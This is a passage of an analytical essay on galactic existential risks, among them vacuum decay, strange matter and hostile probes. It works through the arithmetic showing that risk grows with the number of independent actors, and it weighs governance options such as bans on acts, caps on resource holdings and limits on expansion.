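Forethought lists this as one of three great harms of ungoverned expansion, but doubts how much a race could waste. A Dyson swarm cannot extract most of a star's energy quickly, because it collects light only as fast as the star emits it. The slowest launch plan that Armstrong and Sandberg considered would use 11,400 years of sunlight, or about two millionths of what the Sun will emit over the next five billion years. Even a thousand such launches would use only about 0.2 per cent. Racers could burn most of a star's energy only if they found a much faster way to release it, such as taking the star apart for fuel.

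Even a race that used few resources could put the wrong people in charge. Forethought worries that it would favour "locust" value systems, whose holders want only to acquire and consume resources. But a settler with kinder aims could expand just as fast by postponing building. The delay would lose little, for the same reason that Bostrom thought safety more important than speed. Keeping those aims intact would be difficult, because crossing the Milky Way at ten light-years per step would take about 10,000 generations of colonies, and any colony that stopped to use its star's resources for itself would fall behind.

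In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), how descendants behave also depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. If they could agree beforehand on who gets which stars, and enforce the agreement, nobody would gain by racing to arrive first.

### Physical catastrophes

Jordan Stone lists galactic existential risks and guesses how likely each is to be possible, and how likely it would be to end a galactic civilisation if it happened. The last column below is the product of the two guesses.

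| Danger | Possible | Would end a galactic civilisation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | 68% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Interaction with other universes | 10% | 100% | 10% |
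| Social collapse or loss of values | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% | 5% |

These are one author's guesses, and the individual numbers should not carry much weight. Stone used 10 per cent for most of the speculative physics to express ignorance, and said that a conservative figure would be closer to 1 per cent. If the ten dangers were independent, the table would imply a 99.6 per cent chance that at least one is both real and fatal. But Stone has since put the chance that such risks are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20 and 70 per cent, depending on the day.

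### Vacuum decay

Of these possible harms, physicists have studied vacuum decay the most. The Higgs field, which fills all of space and gives particles their mass, may be metastable. This means it is stable for now but could fall into a lower-energy state, much as a ball resting in a hollow halfway up a hill would roll down if something pushed it over the rim. If the field crossed into that state in one place, a bubble of the new state would form and could expand at nearly the speed of light. Inside it, particles and forces would behave differently, and atoms as we know them would not survive.

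Whether a bubble grows depends on its size. In a simple model, a bubble of radius R has energy

E = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ΔV

where σ is the energy cost of each unit of wall area and ΔV is the energy released by each unit of volume inside. The wall dominates in a small bubble, which shrinks and disappears. If the radius exceeds 2σ/ΔV, each further step outwards releases more energy than the extra wall costs, and nothing in the model stops the growth.

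The physicist Lev Okun, who studied the idea with two colleagues in 1974, recalls in *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow* that his back shivered when he first thought a collider might create a bubble. He reassured himself that nature had already produced every possible collision, but a colleague objected that nobody had ever collided two lead nuclei. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* reports that the first published discussion of the danger dismissed it for foreseeable human technology, because cosmic rays naturally collide at such high energies.

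The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, suggests that the vacuum is metastable, given the best current measurements. However, this conclusion extends the theory to energies far beyond any experiment, and the measurements are still compatible with a stable vacuum. A metastable vacuum should last a long time if left alone. Silver (2026), in *An Empty Threat*, calls decay improbable for timescales far exceeding the age of the universe.

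To trigger vacuum decay, someone would have to create a bubble large enough to grow. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that the smallest such bubble would need only about 500 joules, roughly the energy it takes to lift a 50-kilogram person by one metre. The difficulty is concentrating that energy into a tiny space as about a thousand overlapping Higgs bosons, the particles associated with the field. A collision between a few particles has a probability of only around e^−1000 of producing this arrangement, however energetic it is. Even on the most optimistic assumptions, there have been fewer than e^160 sufficiently energetic cosmic-ray collisions, so the expected number of bubbles they have produced is below 10^−360.

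This is very reassuring about cosmic rays and colliders that work in the same way, but less so about what an advanced civilisation might do on purpose. Strumia finds that nature has never brought a thousand such particles together in one collision, so the survival of the universe is not evidence that doing so would be safe. The hot early universe does not settle the matter either, because heat also strengthens the barrier that keeps the field in place. In a 2026 update, Strumia suggests that a deliberately arranged collision might work, but the result depends on approximations and favourable assumptions. He calls the scenario unrealistic and says a large safety margin is built into fundamental physics.

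Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, surveyed 105 researchers and received 20 replies. The average estimate of the probability that the vacuum is metastable was 45.6 per cent, but the answers fell into three groups. Seven respondents answered between 70 and 95 per cent, seven answered 10 per cent or less, and six answered 50 per cent, often to indicate that nobody could know.

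The respondents then assumed that the vacuum was metastable and estimated the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay. Eleven said there was no chance, while five put it at 90 per cent or more. If these figures are right, the reported average of 18.8 per cent must be wrong, because five answers of at least 90 per cent among 20 replies would give an average of at least 22.5 per cent. Even a correct average would represent few respondents' views, because their answers differed so much.

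Respondents who answered zero most often argued that if decay could be induced, it would already have happened. Strumia's calculations weaken this argument, at least for the Higgs field, because an engineer could create arrangements that have not occurred in nature. Those who gave the highest answers argued that a civilisation with unlimited technology could do anything the laws of physics allow. Some physicists declined to take part for fear of alarming headlines, and Stone and colleagues suspect that the same fear led some respondents to give lower answers.

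Stone's guess of 50 per cent in the table is close to the survey's figure for metastability. A commenter objected that the chance of metastability is not the same as the chance that someone could trigger decay. Stone answered that sufficiently advanced technology can bring about whatever the laws of physics permit. The commenter replied that physics can describe a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms. The commenter's reply seems right, and it also counts against the survey respondents who made Stone's argument. Multiplying the survey's two averages gives a rough but better supported estimate of about 9 per cent for the chance that the vacuum is metastable and that technology could trigger its decay.

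A controller could cause vacuum decay by accident in an experiment, threaten to cause it as the ultimate deterrent, or risk it to obtain energy. Strumia speculates about containing a bubble and using it as a power source, though he says that such control is not established and involves dangerously short timescales. The survey's respondents suggested that triggering decay might take particle accelerators as wide as the Sun, or artificial black holes. A star's output would matter mainly for building and running such equipment, since the bubble itself needs so little energy.

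Nobody could see the bubble coming much before it arrived, and no known defence would stop it. Galaxies that the expansion of the universe had already carried out of its reach would be safe.

### Strange matter and hostile probes

Ordinary matter consists mostly of protons and neutrons, which contain two kinds of quark. Strange matter would include a third, the strange quark. Some physicists have suggested that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary matter, in which case a small lump, called a strangelet, could convert the matter it touched into more strange matter. A controller might make strange matter by compressing ordinary matter to extreme densities, in an experiment or as a weapon. Colliding neutron stars might also produce it naturally.

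Strange matter would be easier to contain than vacuum decay. It has to travel through space and hit something, so the gaps between stars would slow it. A positively charged strangelet would repel atomic nuclei, which are also positive, so a runaway conversion probably requires a negatively charged one. The cosmic-ray argument applies here too, since planets and moons have survived billions of years of natural collisions. Stone thinks a very advanced civilisation could probably deal with strange matter, although much might be lost if it did not act quickly. This fits poorly with the 80 per cent in the table.

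Known physics allows hostile self-replicating probes. A controller could launch one probe programmed to copy itself and attack any planet that showed signs of technology. The copies would gather their own material and energy, so the controller might need few resources to start the attack. The motive could be conquest, hatred, or a wish to kill future rivals while they were weak. A badly programmed mining probe might do similar damage by accident.

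Probes differ from vacuum decay because their targets can fight back. One critic of Stone's list expects advanced civilisations to watch for hostile machines and destroy them before they build up enough force. Stone now thinks such a probe might be easy to defend against unless someone released it in uninhabited space, where it could multiply for thousands of years before meeting resistance. If so, a civilisation that has settled only part of a galaxy is in more danger than one that has settled and watches all of it.

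### How likely extreme harm is

The main reason to think extreme harm unlikely is that few people want it. A comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* contrasts fanatics with "pure conquerors", who want power but have no reason of their own to make anyone suffer forever. Conquerors would also be more open to compromise and changing their minds. Most people who seek wealth and power are probably closer to conquerors than to sadists, and with a star's resources, they could satisfy almost any ordinary desire without hurting anybody.

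Extreme harm can happen without anyone wanting it. A controller who is indifferent to digital minds might torment them for some useful purpose, and two controllers who both dislike suffering might still cause it if a threat between them went wrong. This makes extreme harm more plausible, but each route has several steps. Suppose that suffering as a by-product requires four things: digital minds can suffer, useful work involves such minds, the controller fails to notice or care, and nobody stops it. If each has an even chance given the ones before, the total probability is about 6 per cent. Nobody has good evidence for any of the four figures, but a probability near 6 per cent would be high enough to take seriously, even though the harm would be unlikely for any one controller. The chance that at least one controller causes such suffering rises with the number of controllers.

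S-risks are measured against Earth's past suffering, so the threshold also becomes easier to reach as civilisation grows. A galaxy with ten thousand hellish star systems and ten billion good ones would exceed it many times over, even though only one system in a million would be bad. People who add up happiness and suffering might still think such a galaxy well worth having, but those who give priority to preventing the worst lives would not.

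Motives matter less for vacuum decay because, if physics allows it, one accident would be enough. Still, Stone thinks the most likely reason for someone to set off a galactic catastrophe is to end suffering that nobody could stop in any other way. If so, torment confined to one controller's territory could endanger everyone else, so the neighbours would have a selfish reason to prevent it.

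## Why the danger grows with the number of independent actors

One actor might control a star for a billion years without causing a catastrophe that spreads. But a settled galaxy could have billions of such actors, and a single failure among them would be enough to cause a catastrophe such as vacuum decay. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog named this worry the vulnerable universe hypothesis, according to Stone's *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026). The hypothesis is that a widely spread, ungoverned civilisation would eventually trigger such a catastrophe. This claim rests on a short calculation.

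### The arithmetic

Suppose each settled star system has a probability p of starting a galactic catastrophe in any one century. It gets through the century without starting one with probability 1 − p. If N systems act independently for T centuries, they all avoid disaster with probability (1 − p)^(NT). The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^(NT) ≈ 1 − e^(−pNT)

where the approximation holds if p is small. Take p to be one in a trillion, which would make any single system look almost perfectly safe. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe for different numbers of systems. The last row, with 100 billion, is about half the stars in the Milky Way.

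| Settled systems | One century | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | over 99.99% |
| 100 billion | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

For 100 billion systems to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, pNT must be about 0.1, where p is the risk per system per century, N is the number of systems and T is the number of centuries. A billion years is ten million centuries, so NT is 10^18 and p must be about 10^−19. Ord thinks that getting a civilisation's risk down to 1 per cent per century might not be very hard, but he is less sure that anyone could get it down to 0.00000000001 per cent. He adds that the actual probability has to be this low, but nobody needs to be equally confident of having achieved it.

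The risk of catastrophe could become high long before a civilisation had filled the galaxy. Suppose settlers take ten million years to reach all 100 billion systems, and the settled area grows with the square of time because the galaxy is a flat disc. If p is one in a trillion, the first catastrophe would have an even chance of starting within about 600,000 years, when settlers had reached a third of one per cent of those systems.

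Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied the same formula to people on one planet who could each end civilisation, for example with an engineered microbe. If there are E such people and each has an annual probability P of doing it, the median time to disaster is about 0.7/(EP) years. For a million people with a one-in-a-billion annual chance each, that is about 700 years. To see how many people might one day have the skills, Sotos counted the names on papers about genetic techniques published over eight years and found more than 1.5 million. He recommended a separate calculation for each planet, because a single attack would probably not end civilisation on all of them. That reasoning does not apply to galactic existential risks, which by definition threaten all of them.

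### Who counts as an actor

Real actors would not all be equally dangerous, so *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) counts an actor with a thousand times the usual probability as a thousand usual actors. One star system with a one-in-a-thousand chance per century would then add as much risk as a billion systems at one in a trillion. A hundred such systems would double the risk of the whole galaxy. The total risk may therefore depend mostly on a few of the most dangerous systems, in which case a civilisation would gain little by making its typical system safer.

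Ord suspects that N should count governments rather than people. A well-run star system can stop its most reckless citizen, so doubling its population need not double the chance that it destroys everything, but doubling the number of independently governed systems might double the overall risk. N should also exclude systems that lack the resources to cause such destruction. According to *Destroying the universe*, triggering vacuum decay looks very unlikely with the resources of one solar system, at least in the near term. If triggering it took the output of a hundred stars, our galaxy would have room for about a billion capable actors at most. If each had a one-in-a-trillion chance of triggering it per century, their combined risk would be 0.1 per cent per century, which would still make a catastrophe almost certain within a million years.

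### Two effects of settlement

Spreading out does protect against some dangers. In a comment on Stone's essay, Ord uses a simple model to separate dangers to one planet from dangers to all of them. In his model, each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying its own civilisation, and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilisation everywhere. As long as one planet survives the century, its people can resettle the others.

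| Planets | All fail separately in one century | One destroys everything | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | practically 0 | 63% | 63% |

Total risk is lowest at six planets. A seventh would add more galactic risk than the local risk it removes as a backup. Stone infers that some intermediate number of separate settlements is safest, and expects a civilisation to keep revising its estimate of that number as it learns more physics.

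Ord chose his figures arbitrarily, but the safest number of planets is not very sensitive to them. If the chance that a planet destroys everything were one in a trillion instead of one in a million, the best number would rise only from six to twelve. Each extra planet cuts the local risk tenfold, so a handful removes nearly all of it. If there is no galactic risk, however, more planets are always safer.

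The model overstates the safety of small civilisations by assuming that planets fail independently. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes *The Precipice*, in which Ord says that the risks from disease, war and tyranny are somewhat correlated across planets, and that those from unaligned AI and vacuum collapse are almost completely correlated. Ideologies and hostile software can also be transmitted at the speed of light. Six planets that traded and communicated with one another might fail together much more often than once in a million centuries. The assumption that survivors can rebuild has more support. One commenter on Stone's essay argued that widely distributed backups would make local damage temporary if the rest of civilisation had the same governance and enough matter to restore what was lost.

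### Risk that falls over time

The formula assumes that p never changes. If the total risk falls fast enough, a civilisation can survive indefinitely. Suppose the expected number of catastrophes is 0.1 in the first century and halves every century after that. The sum 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … is 0.2, so the chance of surviving forever is e^(−0.2), or about 82 per cent.

A slower fall would only delay the civilisation's end. If the expected number were 0.1 in the first century, half of 0.1 in the second, a third of 0.1 in the third and so on, the sum would grow without limit, but so slowly that the civilisation would have about a 19 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, compared with practically none at a constant 0.1.

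The risk to the whole civilisation, pN, has to fall. N rises during expansion, so each system must become safer faster than new ones appear. This could happen if new settlements inherited what older ones had learned. Accidents might become rarer, because a civilisation that had finished its dangerous experiments would have no reason to repeat them. Defences might improve too, but Sotos gives a reason to doubt that they would end the danger. If there are a million possible attacks and each takes a year to counter, a civilisation could stay exposed for a million years even as its defences constantly improved.

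### Dangers that may not exist

If physics forbids every galactic catastrophe, p is zero and the total risk remains zero for any number of star systems. Stone puts the chance that such risks are real at 20 to 70 per cent, and "almost inevitable" applies only if they are. Even if a large ungoverned civilisation would certainly trigger any danger that existed, its chance of escaping would be between 30 and 80 per cent on Stone's figures. When commenters questioned the 2025 title, *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone explained that "probably" meant just over 50 per cent.

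With this kind of uncertainty, the chance of survival should be calculated for each possible value of p and then averaged. Suppose there is an even chance that p is zero and an even chance that it is two in a trillion. The average is one in a trillion, and putting that average into the formula gives 100 billion systems a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving for 10,000 years. The correct answer is just over 50 per cent, because there is an even chance that p is zero, in which case survival is certain.

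Long survival would be good evidence against large risks, but not against very small ones. If a civilisation began with even odds between no danger and a 10 per cent danger per century, 5,000 years without disaster would make it more than 99 per cent confident that it was safe. The same 5,000 years would provide almost no evidence about a danger of one in ten million per century, which would have a 63 per cent chance of striking within a billion years. Stone compares the problem to distinguishing a coin that always lands heads from one that lands heads 99.9999999 per cent of the time.

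Life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years, but this is also weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to notice if it had not. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom instead use the date of Earth's formation. They argue that if sterilising catastrophes were common, most observers would find themselves on planets that formed early, whereas Earth formed rather late. They conclude that a habitable planet suffers such a catastrophe at most about once per billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that if the rate is constant, a planet's chance of surviving for a given time is the same whenever it formed, so Earth's age shows nothing about dangers that only strike existing planets. The argument does work for dangers that would also have stopped planets from forming, such as vacuum decay. But a rate of once per billion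 years would still make destruction in the next billion years more likely than not.

The possibility of aliens is another reason for caution about relying on the past. If they exist, some of the N actors are outside human control, and alien civilisations may have become numerous only recently. Stone even says that if aliens exist, there is no long-term future. That conclusion holds only if galactic risks are real, aliens are close enough for the effects to reach us, and none of their governments is much better than ours might be.

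### Shared values and shared designs

The formula also assumes that the actors are independent. Suppose a civilisation sends an AI governor to each of a thousand star systems, and each design has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw. At least one governor is almost certain to be flawed if the designs are unrelated, but the chance falls to 1 per cent if all the governors are copies of one design. If one failure anywhere is fatal, copying is therefore about a hundred times safer.

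Copying does not help in the same way with harm confined to one territory. The expected number of flawed governors is ten in either case, and identical copies bring a 1 per cent chance that all thousand systems go wrong together. (Copies might also come to behave differently if they had different experiences.)

Actors could become alike without sharing a design if they came to share values. Stone regards this moral convergence as one of the strongest reasons to be less alarmed. If moral realism is correct, some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and advanced civilisations might all discover the same ones. Similar evolutionary pressures, similar AI systems or the advantages of cooperation might also push them towards agreement. It would be enough for them all to refuse to risk destroying the galaxy, even if they disagreed about art, religion or how to live. Almost any goal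 gives an actor a reason to refuse, including conquest, because a conqueror needs something left to rule.

This argument is stronger than it may first appear, because it does not require people to be good. But convergence would have to be nearly complete. If all but one in a billion of 100 billion systems agreed, a hundred would still dissent. If each of those had a 1 per cent chance per century of causing a catastrophe, the risk to the galaxy would be back to 63 per cent per century.

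Agreement about morality could even be dangerous. Civilisations that converged on preventing extreme suffering might also converge on ending it through a galactic catastrophe, as Stone fears. Moral convergence is reassuring only if they also prevent the suffering, or agree that destroying everything is never an acceptable way to end it.

Distance could cause lasting differences between space settlements. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, some twenty times as long as people have had writing. In an essay excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2018), Torres expects settlers to create their own cultures, languages and governments as they move from Earth to Mars and on to other stars. Settlers who redesigned their own minds could come to differ more than any two human societies do. The race for territory that Hanson describes might make frontier colonies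 more alike, but it would do so by favouring speed over caution.

Torres concludes that colonisation could make human extinction more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, rejects this as a Hobbesian picture, in which settlers without a common ruler always threaten one another, and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. The reply may be right about war, but under the vulnerable universe hypothesis, one careless experiment would be enough to cause a catastrophe even in a peaceful galaxy. History offers little guidance on whether values would converge closely enough to prevent this, since all human societies have shared one planet and very similar brains.

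### What persistent risk does to the value of the future

If the danger never goes away, the far future is worth much less than its size suggests. David Thorstad makes this argument in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose each century of civilisation has value v, and each carries the same risk r of ending it. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

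A risk of 20 per cent per century makes the whole future worth four centuries, and a risk of 0.1 per cent makes it worth 999 centuries. The billions of years that stars could provide hardly matter, because civilisation is so unlikely to survive that long.

The same calculation implies that, beyond some point, settling more star systems may add little expected value. A hundred billion systems produce a hundred billion times as much value per century as one, but if their risks are independent, they also run about a hundred billion times the risk, so the two effects cancel. With p at one in a trillion, the expected total is about a trillion system-centuries in either case, and the larger civilisation gets through them sooner. One system could not last that long, because its star would burn out. But if each system lasted ten billion years, ten thousand of them would provide 63 per cent of the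 maximum, and filling the rest of the galaxy could add only the other 37 per cent. Ord also raises the possibility that, in the worst case, settling other stars adds no expected value.

Thorstad argues against the belief that high risk makes prevention enormously valuable. In his basic model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, however high the risk is. He also considers a future whose value grows with the cube of time, as it might if settlers spread in every direction. The same cut is then worth about 60 present-day centuries if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but 75 billion if it is 0.02 per cent. In this second model, high risk makes prevention less valuable because the people it saves will soon face the same danger again.

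Reducing existential risk is worth far more if the danger is temporary. If a 20 per cent risk per century lasts for two centuries and then falls to 0.1 per cent, cutting the first century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries. (The paper's prose gives 160, but its formula and table give 16.) If the dangerous period lasts for 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad doubts the common view that settling space will end the dangerous period. Ord puts natural existential risk at one in ten thousand this century and the total at one in six, so removing every natural danger would hardly change the total. Thorstad accepts that people spread across many light-years might have years to prepare for some disasters, though people won't be that spread out for millennia. Even then, they would have no warning of vacuum decay.

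Thorstad also doubts that anything people do today could change the risk in very distant centuries, though he leaves aside the proposal that AI might place civilisation under a single entity able to manage such risks. Proposals to govern expansion aim to make such a lasting change. If rules that travelled with the first settlers cut p from 10^−12 to 10^−19, the expected value of a galaxy of 100 billion systems over the next billion years would be about a million times as large. On the same assumptions, removing the danger for only one century would add about ten per cent.

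## Rules on acts, holdings and expansion

The chance of a galactic catastrophe depends mostly on p, the risk that one actor causes it in a given century, and N, the number of actors. A ban on dangerous acts lowers p if actors obey it, and a cap on holdings lowers p by denying actors the resources to carry out such acts. A limit on expansion keeps N small. Harm confined to one territory depends on how each controller treats the minds in its power, and only a ban on acts directly addresses that treatment.

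All these rules are hard to write. A ban needs a definition of the forbidden act that still works for minds nobody has built yet. A cap needs a unit, a number and a way to decide what counts as a single holder. A limit on expansion needs a boundary and, unless it is meant to be permanent, a date or event that ends it.

### Bans on acts

A short list of bans would leave settlers free to do everything else. Forethought models this approach on the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which enforces contracts, protects property and defends its citizens, but provides no welfare. The AI Futures Project's plan for space includes bans on torture and slavery. The group left the plan out of the main text of *AI 2040* because, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), it feared that auctions of galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

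The plan acknowledges uncertainty about exactly what the bans would forbid. Commenters quote it as saying that an advanced superintelligence might have to reflect at some length to find the precise boundaries. One open question is what counts as a "negatively-valenced" experience, meaning one that feels bad to whoever has it. Another is whether there are mitigating factors, such as a bad experience being necessary for a very good life.

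Existing law does not settle these questions. The United Nations Convention against Torture (1984) defines torture as severe pain or suffering that someone inflicts intentionally, for a purpose such as punishment or extracting a confession, with the involvement of a public official. It excludes pain that results from lawful punishment. A company whose digital workers suffered could say that it did not intend the suffering and that no official was involved. A controller who wrote the laws of a star system could make torment a lawful punishment.

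A ban on all severe suffering would close these gaps, but it would also forbid childbirth and grief. Asking about mitigating factors is therefore reasonable, though any exception could become a loophole. One commenter noticed that the wording might be read as covering "mindcrime", the mistreatment of minds inside computer simulations. A controller could then argue that the suffering was justified because it made the simulation's predictions more accurate.

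Slavery is no easier to define. The 1926 Slavery Convention defines it as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises the powers of ownership. The owner of a computer running a digital mind can pause, copy or delete that mind, so on a literal reading, every mind on someone else's computer is a slave. If the rule required only consent, a designer could build minds that always consented. Another commenter suggests a right to leave, which would help, but a digital mind can leave only if somebody elsewhere agrees to run it.

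Small errors in the definition would matter at this scale. A controller using a billionth of the Sun's output could run about 1.9 × 10^16 minds. If the rule wrongly classed one in a million of them as unable to suffer, 19 billion minds, more than twice the number of people alive today, would have no protection.

### Could AI settle the definitions?

One commenter asked why the delegates in *AI 2040* stop at torture and slavery. The commenter argued that AI systems good enough at philosophy to define both could probably solve most other moral problems with a little more time, so the delegates could find out what an ideal civilisation would look like before negotiating the treaty. The commenter also found no explanation of how the AI had become so good at philosophy, and doubted that this skill comes automatically with intelligence.

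One of the scenario's authors replied that using AI to solve nearly all of these problems is basically the right approach, and that the team described particular rules to make the outcome concrete. The author agreed that making AI good at philosophy may be very hard and may not happen by default, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully. The scenario relies on a long period in which many people can use AI of roughly human ability and, with luck, make progress.

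The concession matters because nobody knows how to check an AI's answer. Engineers can test a bridge design by loading a model until it breaks, but a wrong theory of suffering might never visibly fail, because nobody would count complaints from minds it classed as unconscious as evidence against it. One fallback would be to forbid whatever any credible theory counts as torture. This would rule out some harmless computing, but a controller with a whole star could probably do without it.

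Others doubt that the two bans are enough, even if well defined. A commenter objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics, because a society without torture or slavery could still waste most of what it held. A defender replied that the obvious alternative is an all-out contest for control of the future, and that agreements to live and let live have worked better than religious wars. The defender admitted that a ban on brainwashing would be harder to define, which matters because a settler who could brainwash a population would not need to enslave it.

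### Bans on dangerous physics

A ban on triggering vacuum decay has no such moral difficulty, since almost everyone would want it. The problem is describing the forbidden experiment. Strumia's calculations suggest defining it as any attempt to concentrate about a thousand Higgs bosons in one tiny region. A general ban on high-energy experiments would restrict the wrong thing, because the calculations show that the hard part is arranging the energy rather than supplying it.

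A list of forbidden experiments can include only known dangers, and Stone guesses that at least half of all galactic existential risks are still undiscovered. Lawmakers could instead require approval for any experiment that creates conditions nature has never produced. That would cover many unknown dangers but also much ordinary science, since laboratories on Earth already reach temperatures far colder than any known place in nature. The approving body would have to decide which new conditions were dangerous, still without knowing the physics.

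### Caps on holdings

Stone's proposed cap avoids the need to describe each experiment. It would keep every holder's resources below the smallest amount that would let a civilisation start a galactic catastrophe, whether that turned out to be one star system or a million. It might prevent dangers that need enormous energy, possibly including vacuum decay, the creation of strange matter and the opening of wormholes. People could still use all the resources in the galaxy, as long as no party exceeded the cap.

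The rule would have to limit stored energy as well as power, because a catastrophe might require a total amount of energy rather than a particular rate of use. If causing one took as much energy as a hundred stars emit in a year, the owner of a single star could store enough in a century. The rule would also need a numerical limit, which physicists cannot yet supply because nobody knows how large the equipment would have to be, and better engineering might shrink it.

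Actors can also get round a cap by pooling their resources. If causing a catastrophe requires the resources of a hundred stars, a hundred holders have to cooperate under a cap of one star each, but only two under a cap of fifty. Stone notes that civilisations might also want to merge for cultural reasons, which would break the rule without any bad intent. Lawmakers would have to regulate alliances and large joint projects as well as ownership. American banking law deals with a similar problem on a smaller scale. Banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and Congress made it a separate crime to split a deposit to avoid the report.

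Some dangers need so little energy that no reasonable cap would stop them. One small self-replicating probe can gather its own resources after launch. Stone also worries about "memetic hazards", contagious ideas harmful enough to bring down a civilisation, and spreading an idea takes only a transmitter. A cap would not stop torment on an astronomical scale either, since a billionth of a star's output is enough to cause it.

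A low cap could make these dangers worse, because it divides the galaxy among more holders. Suppose all 200 billion stars in the Milky Way are settled, each holder has as much as the cap allows, and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of starting a catastrophe that needs little energy.

| Cap per holder | Number of holders | Chance of catastrophe in a century | Chance in a million years |
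|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 200 billion | 18% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 stars | 200 million | 0.02% | 86% |
| 1 million stars | 200,000 | 0.00002% | 0.2% |

The table is based on the assumption that a holder of a million stars is no more likely to cause such a catastrophe than a holder of one. That is doubtful, because the larger holder may govern many more people. But to the extent that N counts governments, as Ord suggests, a cap that protects against dangers that take a lot of energy increases exposure to those that take little, so the best size for the cap depends on which dangers are real.

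### A threshold already in force

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses a resource threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetical operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can also argue that its model does not pose this risk. The Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold, and can change the threshold as technology improves.

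The European threshold triggers scrutiny, whereas Stone's cap would be an absolute limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposes something closer to Stone's cap. Under this draft treaty, countries would ban developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computing power and negotiate to set up an international agency to enforce the ban. No government has adopted the draft.

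Regulators like such thresholds because they can measure computing power before they know what a model can do. But computing power is only a proxy for danger, and the relation between them changes. Astral Codex Ten points out that chips and algorithms improve every year, so an AI system that takes a city-sized data centre to train today may later need only a university's equipment. If better methods halved the necessary computing every year, a model that took 10^25 operations now would take about 10^22 in ten years, a thousandth of the European threshold. Training totals also leave out the computing a model uses after training, when a developer may run many copies or let one copy think for longer.

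A cap on energy would have one advantage over a cap on computing. If the laws of physics set a minimum energy for some catastrophe, no method could cause it with less. But the known minimum for vacuum decay is about 500 joules, so only the size of the equipment could justify a cap of one star, and engineers might find ways to make the equipment smaller.

No threshold based on size can distinguish good uses from bad ones. The computer that Bostrom imagined around a star would perform 10^25 operations, the European threshold, in 10^-17 seconds. Every project on it would exceed that threshold, including a weather simulation, so regulators would have to look at what the computer was doing.

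### What the Outer Space Treaty limits

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty comes closest to an existing limit on expansion. It bars nations from appropriating outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". A country therefore cannot annex Mars by landing there. Whether a company can mine Mars and keep the metal is in dispute.

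In 2015, the US Congress passed a law allowing American citizens to own and sell the space resources they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. More than fifty countries have signed the US-led Artemis Accords, non-binding principles which state that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where crews own their catch without owning the ocean.

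Opponents answer that taking minerals for exclusive use is appropriation by means of use. They can point out that the law of the sea treats deep-seabed minerals differently from fish, since a company needs a licence from an international authority to mine the minerals. Article VI also makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to supervise it, which counts against reading the word "national" in Article II as leaving private companies free. *How to make the future better* says it is unclear which private uses would break the treaty, and suggests settling the question while the amounts are small, because the answer might later apply to very large ones.

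At this scale, the distinction between owning a place and owning the material taken from it no longer makes sense. A builder could turn all of Mercury into solar collectors without ever claiming the planet, because it would own each ton of metal as it was extracted. Under the treaty, launched objects remain the property of their owners, so the builder would own the collectors too, and with enough of them it would control most of the Sun's light. The ban on appropriation by use ought to cover this, but the treaty doesn't specify how much use counts as appropriation. A state that disliked a ruling could also withdraw from the treaty on one year's notice.

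*How to make the future better* suggests adding a clause to new space laws or treaties that bars anyone from leaving the solar system or claiming resources beyond it without international agreement. Another version would permit only journeys verified to be for science. The essay predicts little resistance, since hardly anyone thinks such journeys are close. The lack of resistance is the clause's main attraction, but it may also mean that governments agree without thinking about it and ignore the clause once it conflicts with their interests.

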